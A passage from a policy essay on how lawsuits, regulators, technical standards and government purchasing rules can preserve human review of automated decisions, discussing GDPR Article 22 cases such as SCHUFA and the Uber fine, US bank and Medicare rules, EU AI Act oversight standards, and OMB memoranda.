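The expected cost of lawsuits is low if hardly anyone sues. Surveys have found that more than 80% of American employers use AI in hiring, but there has been little litigation over it, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). Experts suggest that many applicants don't know when software has assessed them. In the example of the screening tool, the employer would have no financial reason to pay the recruiters if the yearly chance of a judgment without them were only 1%.

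Many companies settle before a judge rules on what they did. The tutoring company iTutorGroup, whose hiring software screened out older applicants, settled the federal regulator's age discrimination case against it. Jamison and Chelle still think the case made clear that employers remain responsible for their software. A settlement shows other companies roughly what a claim costs, but not how much human review the law requires.

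Arbitration clauses keep some disputes out of court. In 2011 and 2018 the US Supreme Court upheld clauses that make customers and employees bring their claims individually before a private arbitrator, usually in confidence. This prevents class actions and public rulings. Courts do not always enforce these clauses. Bot Mutiny reports that a federal judge refused to send a customer's lawsuit against the AI company xAI to arbitration because the notice on its sign-up page was not conspicuous enough, but a company can fix that by redesigning the page.

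Even a well-publicised defeat might not lead a company to bring back human reviewers, because it will look for the cheapest way to reduce its legal risk. An employer would choose $200,000 of bias testing over $1 million of recruiters' time if both lowered its risk equally. Workday says it already tests its products to confirm that they do not harm protected groups. If the tests are sound, older applicants will have a fairer chance, and a disparate-impact claim should fail even if no recruiter reads their applications. Human recruiters can discriminate too, so fear of such claims could even lead a company to give them less discretion.

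An insurer has other ways to avoid a claim like the one over nH Predict. It could have a physician sign each denial, though the parties in the litigation over Cigna's batch denials dispute whether a quick signature is enough. If Medicare's rules allowed it, the insurer could also leave the promise that clinicians will decide out of next year's plan documents.

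## What regulators can do with the powers they already have

An insurer that can remove a promise of human review from its own contracts cannot change the rules of the agency that supervises it. Many industries that now use software to make decisions about people already have regulators. Examiners supervise banks, health agencies oversee health insurers, and data protection authorities oversee anyone who handles personal data in the EU. These regulators can often act under laws passed before the software existed.

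An inspector can ask for a company's records before anyone has complained, while a court has to wait for someone to sue. This makes inspection better suited to gradual losses of human judgment. Once the benefits office in the opening example stopped replacing caseworkers, an inspector with authority over it could ask who still checked the software. A regulator can also issue guidance to a whole industry.

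Regulators also know their industry. In *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, Harker (2026) argues that examiners have tools they can use on AI even though recent federal guidance stopped short of setting rules. Patrick Harker helped run the system he describes as head of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, a post he no longer holds. But an agency can pursue only the aims its statute gives it, and few statutes mention human judgment.

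### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 of the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, addresses human involvement. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, traces the idea behind it to a French law of 1978, which barred courts from judging people's behaviour solely by automated processing.

Article 22(1) of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Refusing someone a social benefit has a legal effect. The regulation's preamble gives the examples of automatically refusing an online credit application and recruiting without any human intervention. Under guidelines that European data protection authorities adopted in 2017, human involvement must be meaningful, so a company can't avoid the rule by having an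 employee approve whatever the software recommends.

The second paragraph lists three exceptions. An organisation may let software decide alone if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and protects the person's interests, or if the person has explicitly consented.

Under the third paragraph, an organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. The fourth paragraph allows automated decisions to be based on sensitive data, such as health records or political opinions, only with suitable safeguards and either explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

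An organisation that qualifies for an exception can therefore do without human review in most cases. If an online lender lawfully makes 10,000 automated refusals a year and 2% of the applicants object, its staff must review 200 files. The lender could let most of its experienced loan officers go and still comply, as long as it kept enough to handle the objections.

### SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet Austria

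SCHUFA is a German company that scores people on how likely they are to pay their debts and supplies the scores to lenders and other businesses. After SCHUFA gave a lender negative information about a woman known as OQ, the lender refused her a loan. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and demanded that it erase some entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but it kept the factors and their weights secret. It also said that its customers made the decisions.

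If that argument had succeeded, OQ would have had nobody to ask for an explanation. The lender generally would not know how SCHUFA had arrived at the score, and SCHUFA would have had no duty to tell her because it had decided nothing. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) closed this gap in December 2023 in *OQ v Land Hessen*, usually called the SCHUFA case. It held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led banks to refuse a loan.

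Credit agencies whose scores influence decisions that much therefore need one of the three exceptions. The CJEU also read Article 22 as a prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes it, so an authority need not wait for someone to claim the right. It held that a national law authorising automated decisions must at least give people the right to obtain human intervention, state their view and challenge the result.

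The ruling depends heavily on how lenders use credit scores. As Verfassungsblog (2023) pointed out, it was far from obvious that a score is a decision, and the CJEU relied on the German court's description of how banks use scores. A lender that could show it often approved people with low scores would have a good argument that the ruling did not apply.

This approach is more demanding than the one American judges seem likely to take. An American court would probably be satisfied if caseworkers in the benefits office could overrule a score, whereas a European court following SCHUFA would ask how heavily they relied on it in practice. But the CJEU was worried about arrangements that split the work between two companies, and it might treat a score differently if the office calculated it itself. A government could also pass a law authorising the office to automate its decisions.

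The other important ruling began when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. According to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), her credit score was good, which made the refusal hard to understand. An Austrian court ruled that Dun & Bradstreet had not given her meaningful information about the logic involved, and the court responsible for enforcing that ruling asked the CJEU what the company had to tell her.

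According to the CJEU's press release on the judgment, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. It could, for example, tell her how far different data would have changed the result. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, because most people could not understand it. Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access* adds that the company must also explain any difference between the result it gave CK and the one its profiling produced.

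SCHUFA had cited trade secrecy when it refused to explain its scores, as Idaho had with its Medicaid formula. The CJEU ruled that a company can still claim trade secrecy, but must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see. Rijo reports that an Austrian court applied the ruling in May 2025 and gave the credit agency four weeks to provide a proper explanation.

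Authorities and courts have since used Article 22 against other businesses. Austria's data protection authority found automated credit-scoring indicators unlawful in September 2025. In August 2026 a Berlin court upheld a regulator's order against a solar company that ran automated credit checks on customers before visiting their homes, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026).

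### The fine on Uber

In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000, the largest penalty for automated decisions so far. The Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights group, had complained to the French data protection authority, the CNIL, in 2020 on behalf of 171 Uber drivers and added to the complaint in 2021 (CNIL, *Automated decisions*, 2026). Under the GDPR, the authority in the country where a company has its main European base leads the investigation, so the case moved to the Netherlands.

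The Dutch authority examined Uber's conduct between 2018 and 2022. Uber's software suspended drivers' accounts when it detected signs of fraud, such as needless detours or drivers accepting trips they did not mean to complete. It also monitored customer ratings, and low ratings could lead to a suspension or, if they persisted, permanent removal. The authority found that no human took part in these decisions, which immediately cut off the drivers' income from Uber. It also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about the automated decisions. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* notes that Uber has stopped the violations.

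Uber disputes part of this account. According to Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, the company says that fraud suspensions were usually brief and that software never removed drivers permanently without human review. Uber also calls the fine disproportionate because it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe over low ratings in 2021. It told the Associated Press that it had discontinued the policies years ago (ABC News, *Uber fined nearly $1B by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions of accounts*, 2026). Uber has appealed, and no court has yet given a final ruling.

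The case was a slow remedy for the drivers. The authority announced the fine six years after the complaint and about four years after the conduct had ended. The investigation may have encouraged Uber to change its practices, but the fine came too late to do so. The fine also brings the drivers no compensation. PersonalData.io, a digital-rights group that helped them obtain their data, is preparing a class action to seek it, so the drivers may still have to go through the kind of litigation that a regulator is supposed to spare them.

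The same complaint led to earlier fines of €10 million in 2023 for poor information and €290 million in 2024 for sending drivers' data to the United States. Drivers who could never have afforded such an investigation brought the complaint through one human rights group.

The size of the fine makes the route much more forceful than most private lawsuits. European authorities can fine a company up to 4% of its worldwide annual turnover. Uber's turnover in 2025 was about €44.5 billion, which put the ceiling at roughly €1.78 billion, and the authority imposed a little under half of that. The fine comes to about €6.5 million for each of the 126 drivers Uber mentions, though this exaggerates the penalty because the count leaves out the other years and everyone Uber suspended for suspected fraud. Since the ceiling depends on the company's size and not on the number of people who join, as a damages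 claim does, even a small group of complainants can create a risk that a company would take seriously.

It is less certain that a company will have to pay a fine. PPC Land cites a May 2026 analysis that found courts had annulled, or companies were still contesting, close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in fines announced under the GDPR. Fines are also rare. The Dutch authority imposed one in 0.03% of its cases between 2018 and 2023. Most of those cases were probably minor, so the risk for a large company under investigation is much higher than this. But a smaller employer might reasonably expect never to hear from the authority.

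Many people also never use their rights. In research the Dutch authority published in April 2026, nearly two in five residents did not know they had a right to human intervention when an automated system makes a decision about them. The European Commission has also proposed a rewrite of Article 22 that would make automated decisions easier to justify.

### Model risk in American banks

The United States has no general equivalent of Article 22, so its regulators have to rely on duties specific to each industry. Banks, for instance, must operate safely. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, used this duty as the basis for guidance on model risk. Model risk is the danger that a bank makes bad decisions or loses money because a model is wrong or its staff misuse it.

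The guidance was built around "effective challenge". A bank was supposed to have people who understood a model, had not built it and had enough standing to get it changed. They would question its assumptions before the bank relied on it and keep comparing its predictions with what happened. Suppose a bank uses a model to approve loans to small businesses. A reviewer might find that the model's data came only from years of strong growth, and that borrowers it rated as safe were now defaulting twice as often as predicted. The bank would then have to rebuild the model or restrict its use.

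Under this approach, software can still handle individual applications, but the bank must keep some employees who can tell when the software is wrong. Arkansas's human services department had no such employees when it cut people's home care.

In April 2026 the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced the 2011 guidance on model risk. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the new version still covers testing, independent validation, monitoring and models bought from vendors. The agencies expect it to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It sets no enforceable standards, and examiners will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. Examiners can still object when weak risk management is connected with unsafe practices or a breach of the law, according to KPMG's *Model Risk Management* (2026).

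The new guidance leaves out generative AI and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with some independence) because the agencies consider both too new and fast-changing. It therefore covers a statistical credit score but not a language model that reads a loan application and recommends a refusal. Yet generative and agentic AI could replace most of a loan officer's judgment. The OCC said banks might expand their use of these systems for "material financial decisions", in a report summarised in Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026).

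Supervisors have started to fill this gap with material for examiners. In September, the umbrella group for state regulators, which supervise about 79% of American banks, published questions and risk tiers for examiners (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). The OCC (2026) has produced a framework for examining banks' use of what it calls "Super Intelligence" in everyday business, including credit decisions, payments and fraud detection. The framework covers human control, testing, record-keeping and independent challenge, and extends older work on model risk to newer systems. The three federal agencies also planned a formal request for information about banks' use of AI, but such a request imposes no rules (The Financial Express, *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*).

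*Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reports, citing sources, that by October 2026 banking regulators were doing more to contain AI risks. But recent policies had made it harder for federal examiners to criticise a bank formally over what they found. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee asked their agencies that month to scrap those policies.

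Outsiders cannot easily tell how well any of this works, because examiners keep their findings about individual banks confidential. Confidentiality may make bankers more candid, but someone refused a loan cannot find out whether an examiner ever questioned the model. The guidance is also meant to protect the bank, so an examiner may consider an accurate model safe even if no loan officer ever overrules it.

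### Medicare's rule for private insurers

A Medicare rule deals more directly with individual decisions. The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the programme, pays private insurers to cover about thirty million Americans through Medicare Advantage. In April 2023 it adopted a rule on how these insurers decide whether care is medically necessary, which took effect in January 2024. An insurer must consider the patient's medical history, the physician's recommendations and the clinical notes. It must follow traditional Medicare's coverage criteria where they exist and may add its own only within limits. A physician or another professional with relevant expertise must review the case before the insurer refuses care as unnecessary.

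In a February 2024 memo to insurers, CMS explained how its coverage rule applies to software. An insurer may use an algorithm to predict how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital, but it may not end the care based on that prediction alone. It must reassess the patient and show that she no longer meets the coverage criteria. An insurer would break the rule if it relied on an algorithm that decides from a large set of other people's data instead of the patient's own records.

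A tool might predict 17 days in a nursing facility for each of two 82-year-old women with a broken hip. One is walking by day 14, but the other develops an infection and still cannot stand on day 17. The insurer can use the prediction to plan both stays, but on day 17 it has to read the second woman's notes and keep paying if she still qualifies.

Patients accuse UnitedHealth of a similar practice in the lawsuit over nH Predict. Unlike those patients, CMS can audit an insurer without first persuading a judge that the claim is plausible, and it can fine the insurer or stop it from enrolling new members.

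The rule still leaves algorithms a large role. Schneier and Sanders (2025) say in *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?* that CMS largely endorses insurers' use of them in its guidance. An insurer can lawfully let software choose which patients to reassess and when, and a reviewer who has seen the software's prediction may be inclined to agree with it. In April 2025 CMS dropped a proposal for further protections against discrimination by AI, but it left the 2023 rule on individual patients in place.

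### WISeR

In January 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) began paying companies to screen care with AI. The programme, the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction Model (WISeR), applies to traditional Medicare, in which the government pays for treatment directly and had seldom required approval in advance. CMS planned to run it for six years in six states (Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington). CMS needed no new statute because Congress had already given it the power to test new ways of paying for care.

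WISeR covers a limited list of treatments that CMS considers prone to waste or fraud, including skin substitutes for wounds, implanted nerve stimulators and keyhole surgery for arthritic knees. A doctor can either request approval beforehand or treat the patient first and have the contractor review the claim before Medicare pays. The contractor uses AI and other software to assess the request, but only a licensed clinician can refuse it. Doctors can resubmit a request, and patients can still appeal when Medicare refuses a claim.

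The contractors receive a share of what Medicare saves through their refusals. If a contractor's share were 15%, it could earn $1,500 by refusing a $10,000 procedure but would earn nothing by approving it. CMS adjusts the payments for the quality of the contractors' work, which should discourage careless refusals. Schneier and Sanders report that critics nevertheless say the programme effectively offers a bounty for denying care.

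CMS has a reasonable case for screening these treatments. Unnecessary surgery is dangerous as well as expensive, and Medicare's spending on skin substitutes had risen very steeply. Schneier and Sanders also point out that an agency could use the same technology to approve necessary care faster. As written, WISeR is consistent with the rule for private insurers, since both require a clinician to review a refusal.

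CMS restricts insurers' use of algorithms because an insurer that keeps the money it saves by refusing coverage has a reason to trust a prediction too readily. But under WISeR, CMS gives its own contractors a similar reason. CMS loses nothing by punishing a private insurer that stops looking at individual patients, whereas punishing a WISeR contractor for the same failure would mean disciplining a company that is saving CMS money.

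## How technical standards define human oversight

Medicare's rules require a clinician to review a refusal of coverage, and European data protection law requires human involvement to be meaningful, but neither specifies in much detail what software designers should build. Standards bodies are now trying to supply that detail in technical standards, which are documents that describe an agreed way to make, test or manage something.

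### How a voluntary document gains force

Companies can ignore a standard until a law, a customer or an insurer gives them a reason to follow it. The EU's AI Act gives them one for "high-risk" systems, which include software for hiring, policing and deciding who gets public benefits. The Act sets general requirements for these systems, and harmonised standards translate those requirements into technical specifications, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains.

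The Commission first sends a formal request to CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations whose members are national standards bodies. In June 2021 they set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21. Its working groups write a draft, which the Commission reviews. National bodies then open the draft to public comment and vote on it, in a stage called the enquiry. A draft passes only if enough members approve it and their countries have a large enough share of the population. A second, formal vote normally follows. After CEN and CENELEC publish the standard, the Commission assesses it and may cite it in the EU's Official Journal.

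Once a standard is cited, Article 40 of the Act requires authorities to presume that a system built to it meets the requirements the standard covers. The European Commission restated this rule in its request to the committee.

EN 18286 was the first AI Act standard to get this far. It covers quality management, meaning the procedures a company uses to control how it designs, tests and maintains its AI systems. The draft failed its enquiry in January 2026 because too few countries voted in favour and those countries represented too small a share of the population. It also drew 1,288 comments, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026). CEN and CENELEC approved the standard in June, and it took legal effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert.

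Suppose the vendor of the benefits office's scoring tool sells it in the EU. The Act lets most vendors of high-risk software assess their own compliance. Without a standard, the vendor would have to devise its own procedures and defend them if a regulator asked. If it follows EN 18286, the regulator has to start by presuming that its procedures are adequate. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) cites estimates that complying with the Act can cost as much as €400,000 for some systems, so a small company has good reason to follow the standard.

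A standard can also gain force without being cited in the Official Journal. A bank can write one into a supplier's contract, and a liability insurer can ask for a certificate before it quotes a price. A Texas law that took effect in January 2026 gives companies a defence if they discover a violation through their own review and substantially comply with a recognised risk framework.

### From Article 14 to a draft standard

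Article 14 of the AI Act requires vendors to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse a result, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, this oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights.

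The vendor can build oversight measures into the product, specify measures for the customer to carry out, or do both. The customer must assign oversight to people with enough competence, training and authority. The measures must suit the risks, the system's autonomy and the context in which people use it.

Article 14 does not generally require a person to make or approve each decision. *Human oversight of AI systems*, by In Principle, gives the example of software that decides employees' pay rises. The overseer checks only that the results as a whole meet a set level of parity, and never examines an individual decision. This kind of oversight would not help an employee who deserved a rise for a reason the software could not take into account.

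EN 18286 does not settle how much human oversight is enough. In *Framework that sets out route for compliance with EU AI Act launches* (2026), the British standards body BSI presents the standard as a way to "embed human oversight". But the legal presumption of compliance it gives concerns Article 17, on quality management. A vendor that follows it cannot presume its product also satisfies Article 14, on human oversight.

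JTC 21 is drafting a separate standard for human oversight, prEN 18229-3. The German edition, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), devotes about thirteen pages to oversight. It starts with risk management, where the vendor's tasks include identifying risk scenarios, considering how quickly people must react, and selecting and documenting measures. Other clauses cover overloaded overseers and situations where real-time intervention is technically impossible.

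The benefits tool shows why reaction time and overload matter. If a valid claim gets a high score and the claimant's rent is due in five days, someone has to catch the mistake before then. Three caseworkers who each work seven hours a day can examine 63 claims a day at twenty minutes each. If the tool flags 300 claims a day, they can examine about a fifth of them. The vendor could make the tool flag fewer claims or tell its customers how many caseworkers they need. It could also conclude that spot checks are enough and record its reasons.

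The draft divides oversight measures into continuous monitoring, intervention after an alert, and retrospective review. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, considers real-time oversight potentially the most consequential, because a person can step in before the output takes effect (EDPS, 2025). Under retrospective review, the office might stop the claimant's rent money in March and discover the error in June.

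One clause covers awareness of automation bias, and another covers testing for it. One possible test is to plant 100 wrong scores among ordinary files and count how many the caseworkers catch. If they judge 85 of those files correctly without seeing a score but only 40 when they see one, the tool is weakening their judgment. The vendor could then try hiding the score until the caseworker has formed a view.

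But laboratory results may not carry over to a busy office. The legal scholars Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the Act's focus on vendors does not adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias. A vendor cannot control whether a manager later requires a written justification for every overruled score, as the benefits office did in its second year.

The draft also covers the functions an overseer needs to disregard, override or reverse a result, or to put the system into a safe state. A reverse function would let a caseworker restore a payment the software had stopped. But an office could install this function and still give its staff no time to use it.

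Article 14 is much stricter about remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. A customer may not act on a match unless at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This limits delegation, because software alone may not settle who someone is. The draft standard has clauses on technically blocking unreviewed matches and on keeping the reviewers independent. The German engineering association VDE notes that the law makes exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum where the two-person requirement would be disproportionate.

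### What happens while the standard is unfinished

Germany's public comment period on prEN 18229-3 ended on 7 October 2026, according to DIN, which sells the draft from €105.20. Until the standards are ready, vendors have to rely on national guides, such as a non-binding one from the Spanish regulator AESIA.

To speed up the work, CEN and CENELEC decided in October 2025 to let a draft that passes its enquiry skip the formal vote. The committee then leaves the comments it received for the next version. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls this exceptional and temporary. The law firm CMS reports that several committee members warned that the time-saving measures could undermine consensus. If the oversight standard goes through this way, an objection to its treatment of overloaded staff might have to wait for the second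 edition, by which time vendors would have built their products to the first.

### ISO/IEC 42001 and NIST's framework

Many companies already use ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard that ISO and IEC published in December 2023. It covers how an organisation manages its AI as a whole. To be certified, a company sets its own AI policy and objectives, assesses risks and effects on people, assigns responsibilities, audits itself and corrects problems. It also chooses controls and justifies any it leaves out. An outside auditor then checks that this management system works as the standard requires.

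A lender could let software refuse loan applications and still hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, if the law allowed it and the lender had assessed the risks and named someone responsible. Adam Leon Smith writes in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that the EU's AI Office indicated in May 2024 that the standard did not fully match the final AI Act. The EU does not intend to harmonise the standard, so the certificate brings no presumption of compliance with the Act.

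The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The framework's recommendations fall under four functions called govern, map, measure and manage. Organisations that use it define who is responsible for oversight, and they assess and document their oversight procedures according to their own policies. The framework does not limit what they may delegate.

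Oregon's policy *Human in the loop documentation* (June 2026) links the state's records of human review to NIST's recommendations on clear roles. Under the policy, checking a sample may be enough for repetitive work, such as using AI to read scanned text, but higher-risk uses need more detailed review requirements and concrete safeguards. Before releasing AI-assisted work, the reviewer should be able to say honestly, "I am responsible for this." Oregon sets the rules about how much to check, and NIST provides a common way to organise them.

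In February 2026 NIST announced an initiative on standards for AI agents. Its early work covered security, how agents from different companies can work together, and how organisations identify an agent and control what it may do. Access controls could limit delegation more firmly than a review procedure. If a benefits agency lets an agent read files and draft letters but gives it no access to the payment system, the agent should be unable to stop a payment, even when staff are too busy to check its work. But the agency still chooses which permissions to grant, and a NIST standard would mainly help it enforce that choice.

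JTC 21 had published 18 documents by July 2026 and had 35 under development, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), an official Luxembourg list. The table compares the documents that matter most for human oversight. The dates for the drafts on risk management and logging, and for the draft international guidance on oversight, come from CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1* and DIN's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025).

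| Document | State in 2026 | Effect on delegation |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286, quality management | In legal effect from 14 October | Requires procedures and records |
| prEN 18229-3, human oversight | Draft; German comment period ended 7 October | Covers means of intervention and tests; limits delegation only for biometric identification |
| prEN 18228, risk management | Draft; enquiry from May | Covers how to judge whether risk is acceptable |
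| prEN 18229-1, logging | Draft; enquiry from 28 May | Covers records that a reviewer could check later |
| ISO/IEC 42001, AI management | Published in 2023 | Requires the organisation to manage and document its own choices |
| ISO/IEC 42105, human oversight | Draft; German comment period ended 16 February | Offers guidance only |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Published in 2023; voluntary | Recommends documented roles and procedures |

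### The case for standards

Standards can reach many more institutions than a lawsuit can. The Arkansas home-care litigation changed the practice of one state department after years of work. If a vendor sells the same scoring tool to 200 benefits offices and adds a function for reversing the tool's decisions, all 200 offices get it. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) similarly argues that harmonised standards in general create legal certainty and turn regulation into usable engineering practice.

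National members of CEN and CENELEC, including those outside the EU, also adopt European standards as their own. The AI Act does not bind the United Kingdom, but the British standards body published EN 18286 as a British standard in July 2026. A British vendor that wants European customers can design its products to that standard from the start.

Another advantage is that vendors can still change their products before the Act's high-risk duties apply. The EU has postponed those duties, partly because the standards were late, according to the Official Journal of the European Union (2026). It is also much cheaper for the benefits office to keep a few experienced caseworkers now than to train new ones after everyone who knows how to assess a claim has retired.

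European oversight rules are more likely to spread to other markets when they concern product features than when they concern staff. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) summarises the view that companies can easily divide their AI compliance by market, selling the same model everywhere but supplying the full documentation only in Europe. A vendor still has little reason to remove an override button from the version it sells elsewhere, since keeping it costs almost nothing. But an office in a country without such rules has no legal reason to pay someone to use the button.

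Standards can also arrive late. JTC 21 began work in 2021, and five years later it still had not finished its standard on human oversight. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, argues that conventional standard-setting is unlikely to keep up with the most advanced AI. He proposes that government authorise competing private bodies to certify developers, who would in return get protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of AI. This might produce rules faster, but Ball designed it mainly for physical harm and loss of property, so it would do little about a benefits office that gradually loses its caseworkers.

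### Whether a test can decide who should decide

The main technical objection to oversight standards is that a test can measure how well people oversee a system but cannot determine whether a person should make the decision. A laboratory can report that caseworkers caught 40 of 100 planted errors, but someone still has to decide whether 40 is enough by weighing wrongly stopped payments against the cost of more caseworkers. And if the software made fewer mistakes than the caseworkers, a government would still have to decide whether claimants should be able to have a person judge their case.

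Even measuring oversight is difficult. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a choice between simple checklists, which may be ineffective, and studies of real overseers, which take a lot of resources and depend on the setting. A vendor with a checklist can confirm that an override button exists and that the manual explains it. A researcher would have to study a particular office to learn whether its caseworkers use the button when they should, and might have to repeat the study after each major update. A committee that wants thousands of companies to adopt its standard has a reason to prefer the checklist.

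Standard-setters reply that legislators have already made the value choices. The EU's lawmakers decided which systems are high-risk and that people must be able to oversee them. The committee works out how, and the Commission checks the result before giving it legal effect. EN 18286 turns legal requirements into practical processes that others can verify, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*, and the European consumer organisation ANEC contributed to it from the beginning. The committee's draft on risk management also extends beyond technical faults to fundamental rights and effects on society.

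This reply works well for biometric identification. Lawmakers decided that two people must confirm a match, and engineers can design software that withholds the match until both have answered. The reply is less convincing for benefits, loans and jobs, where the law requires only that oversight suit the risk and context. The committee must therefore write a method for deciding how much oversight is enough, which each vendor applies to its own product. Critics also question who sits on these committees, and in November 2026 the ombudswoman asked for more openness about their work, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

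A measurement can be useful even without an agreed pass mark. If a test showed that caseworkers caught only five of 100 planted errors, the benefits office would struggle to persuade a judge or an inspector that its caseworkers were overseeing the tool effectively. Claimants in Arkansas and Idaho had to sue to get evidence of similar quality.

In slides for a January 2026 CEN-CENELEC event, the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) gave standards on workforce allocation and performance management as examples of the limits of standardisation, because employers and unions negotiate these matters (CEN-CENELEC, 2026). The number of caseworkers a benefits office keeps is arguably also a matter for negotiation, even if the software the office buys meets every standard.

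## How government purchasing rules set terms for AI decisions

A benefits office's contract with its software vendor can let caseworkers inspect how the software reached a score, override that score, reconstruct a decision for an appeal, and stop using the software. If the contract omits any of these rights, the vendor can later refuse it or charge extra for it. Idaho ran into this problem when the publisher of its new assessment would not let Medicaid recipients read the manual. Officials usually negotiate these terms with the vendor, and no legislature votes on them.

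The office has the most bargaining power before it signs the contract. Suppose moving to a rival system would cost $3 million. Once the office depends on the tool, the vendor can refuse any request worth less than that to the office, because the office would lose more by leaving. Leaving becomes even harder as experienced caseworkers retire, since nobody could then process claims by hand during the changeover.

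*Challenging the Machine* (Landau, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024), written after a workshop with officials, technology companies and advocates, recommends ways to keep government decisions open to challenge. It calls for agencies to tell the public before adopting a system, and to tell each person whose case the system helped decide. It also recommends that agencies have an "off-ramp", a way to stop automating decisions even after spending heavily on the technology.

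They also recommend that a system be able to reproduce its decisions, so that the same inputs give the same result when someone challenges it. A claimant who appeals in June against a decision made in March needs the March version of the software. If the tool is a language model that the vendor hosts, the vendor may have replaced that version by then, and some models give different answers to the same question even when the version hasn't changed. The office could require the vendor to keep each version, its settings and its records until the appeal deadline has passed. This is easy to arrange in advance but may be impossible once the vendor has deleted the old version.

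### The American federal rules

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees how US federal agencies are run, issued two memoranda on AI in April 2025. M-25-21 covers how agencies use AI, and M-25-22 covers how they buy it. According to the Federation of American Scientists, they replaced guidance from the Biden administration, which had also required risk assessments and allowed waivers.

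The strictest rules apply to "high-impact" AI. This is AI whose output is "a principal basis" for decisions with a legal or other significant effect on people's rights or safety, according to the definition quoted by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The consultancy ML Strategies (2025) says the subjects covered include civil rights, privacy, health, and access to housing, credit, insurance and employment.

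The words "principal basis" leave agencies some room for interpretation. If the benefits office in the opening example were a federal agency, it could reasonably have said in the first year that the score was not a principal basis for its decisions. By the second year, when the office paid low-scoring claims without reading them, the score clearly was a principal basis. Nobody had bought a new tool or signed a new contract in between, so the agency would have to notice that its habits had changed and reclassify the software.

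Before using a high-impact system, an agency must test it and assess its likely effects. It must then monitor the system, train its operators, provide suitable human oversight and give people a way to appeal. Agencies had 365 days from the memo's release, until early April 2026, to document compliance, according to JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*. An agency that can't comply must safely stop using the system.

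An agency's Chief AI Officer can waive a required safeguard but must report each waiver to OMB and release it publicly, according to the law-firm summary *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI*. The same officer is responsible for promoting AI within the agency, and so has a reason to want the system running. Publishing the waivers offers some protection against this conflict of interest, provided that a journalist or an advocacy group reads them.

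M-25-22 extends these duties to contracts. According to the law firm Hunton, a contract must let the agency regularly monitor and evaluate the system's performance and risks, and must comply with the rules for high-impact uses. The memo also required the government's central purchasing agency to set up an online collection of tools and resources for buying AI. An agency with few contracting staff could then copy a good clause instead of writing its own.

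In December 2025, OMB added to these rules with memorandum M-26-04, which required agencies to include terms in language model contracts that commit vendors to principles of truthfulness and ideological neutrality. The memorandum showed how easily an administration can add a political condition to many contracts, though it had little to do with who makes decisions.

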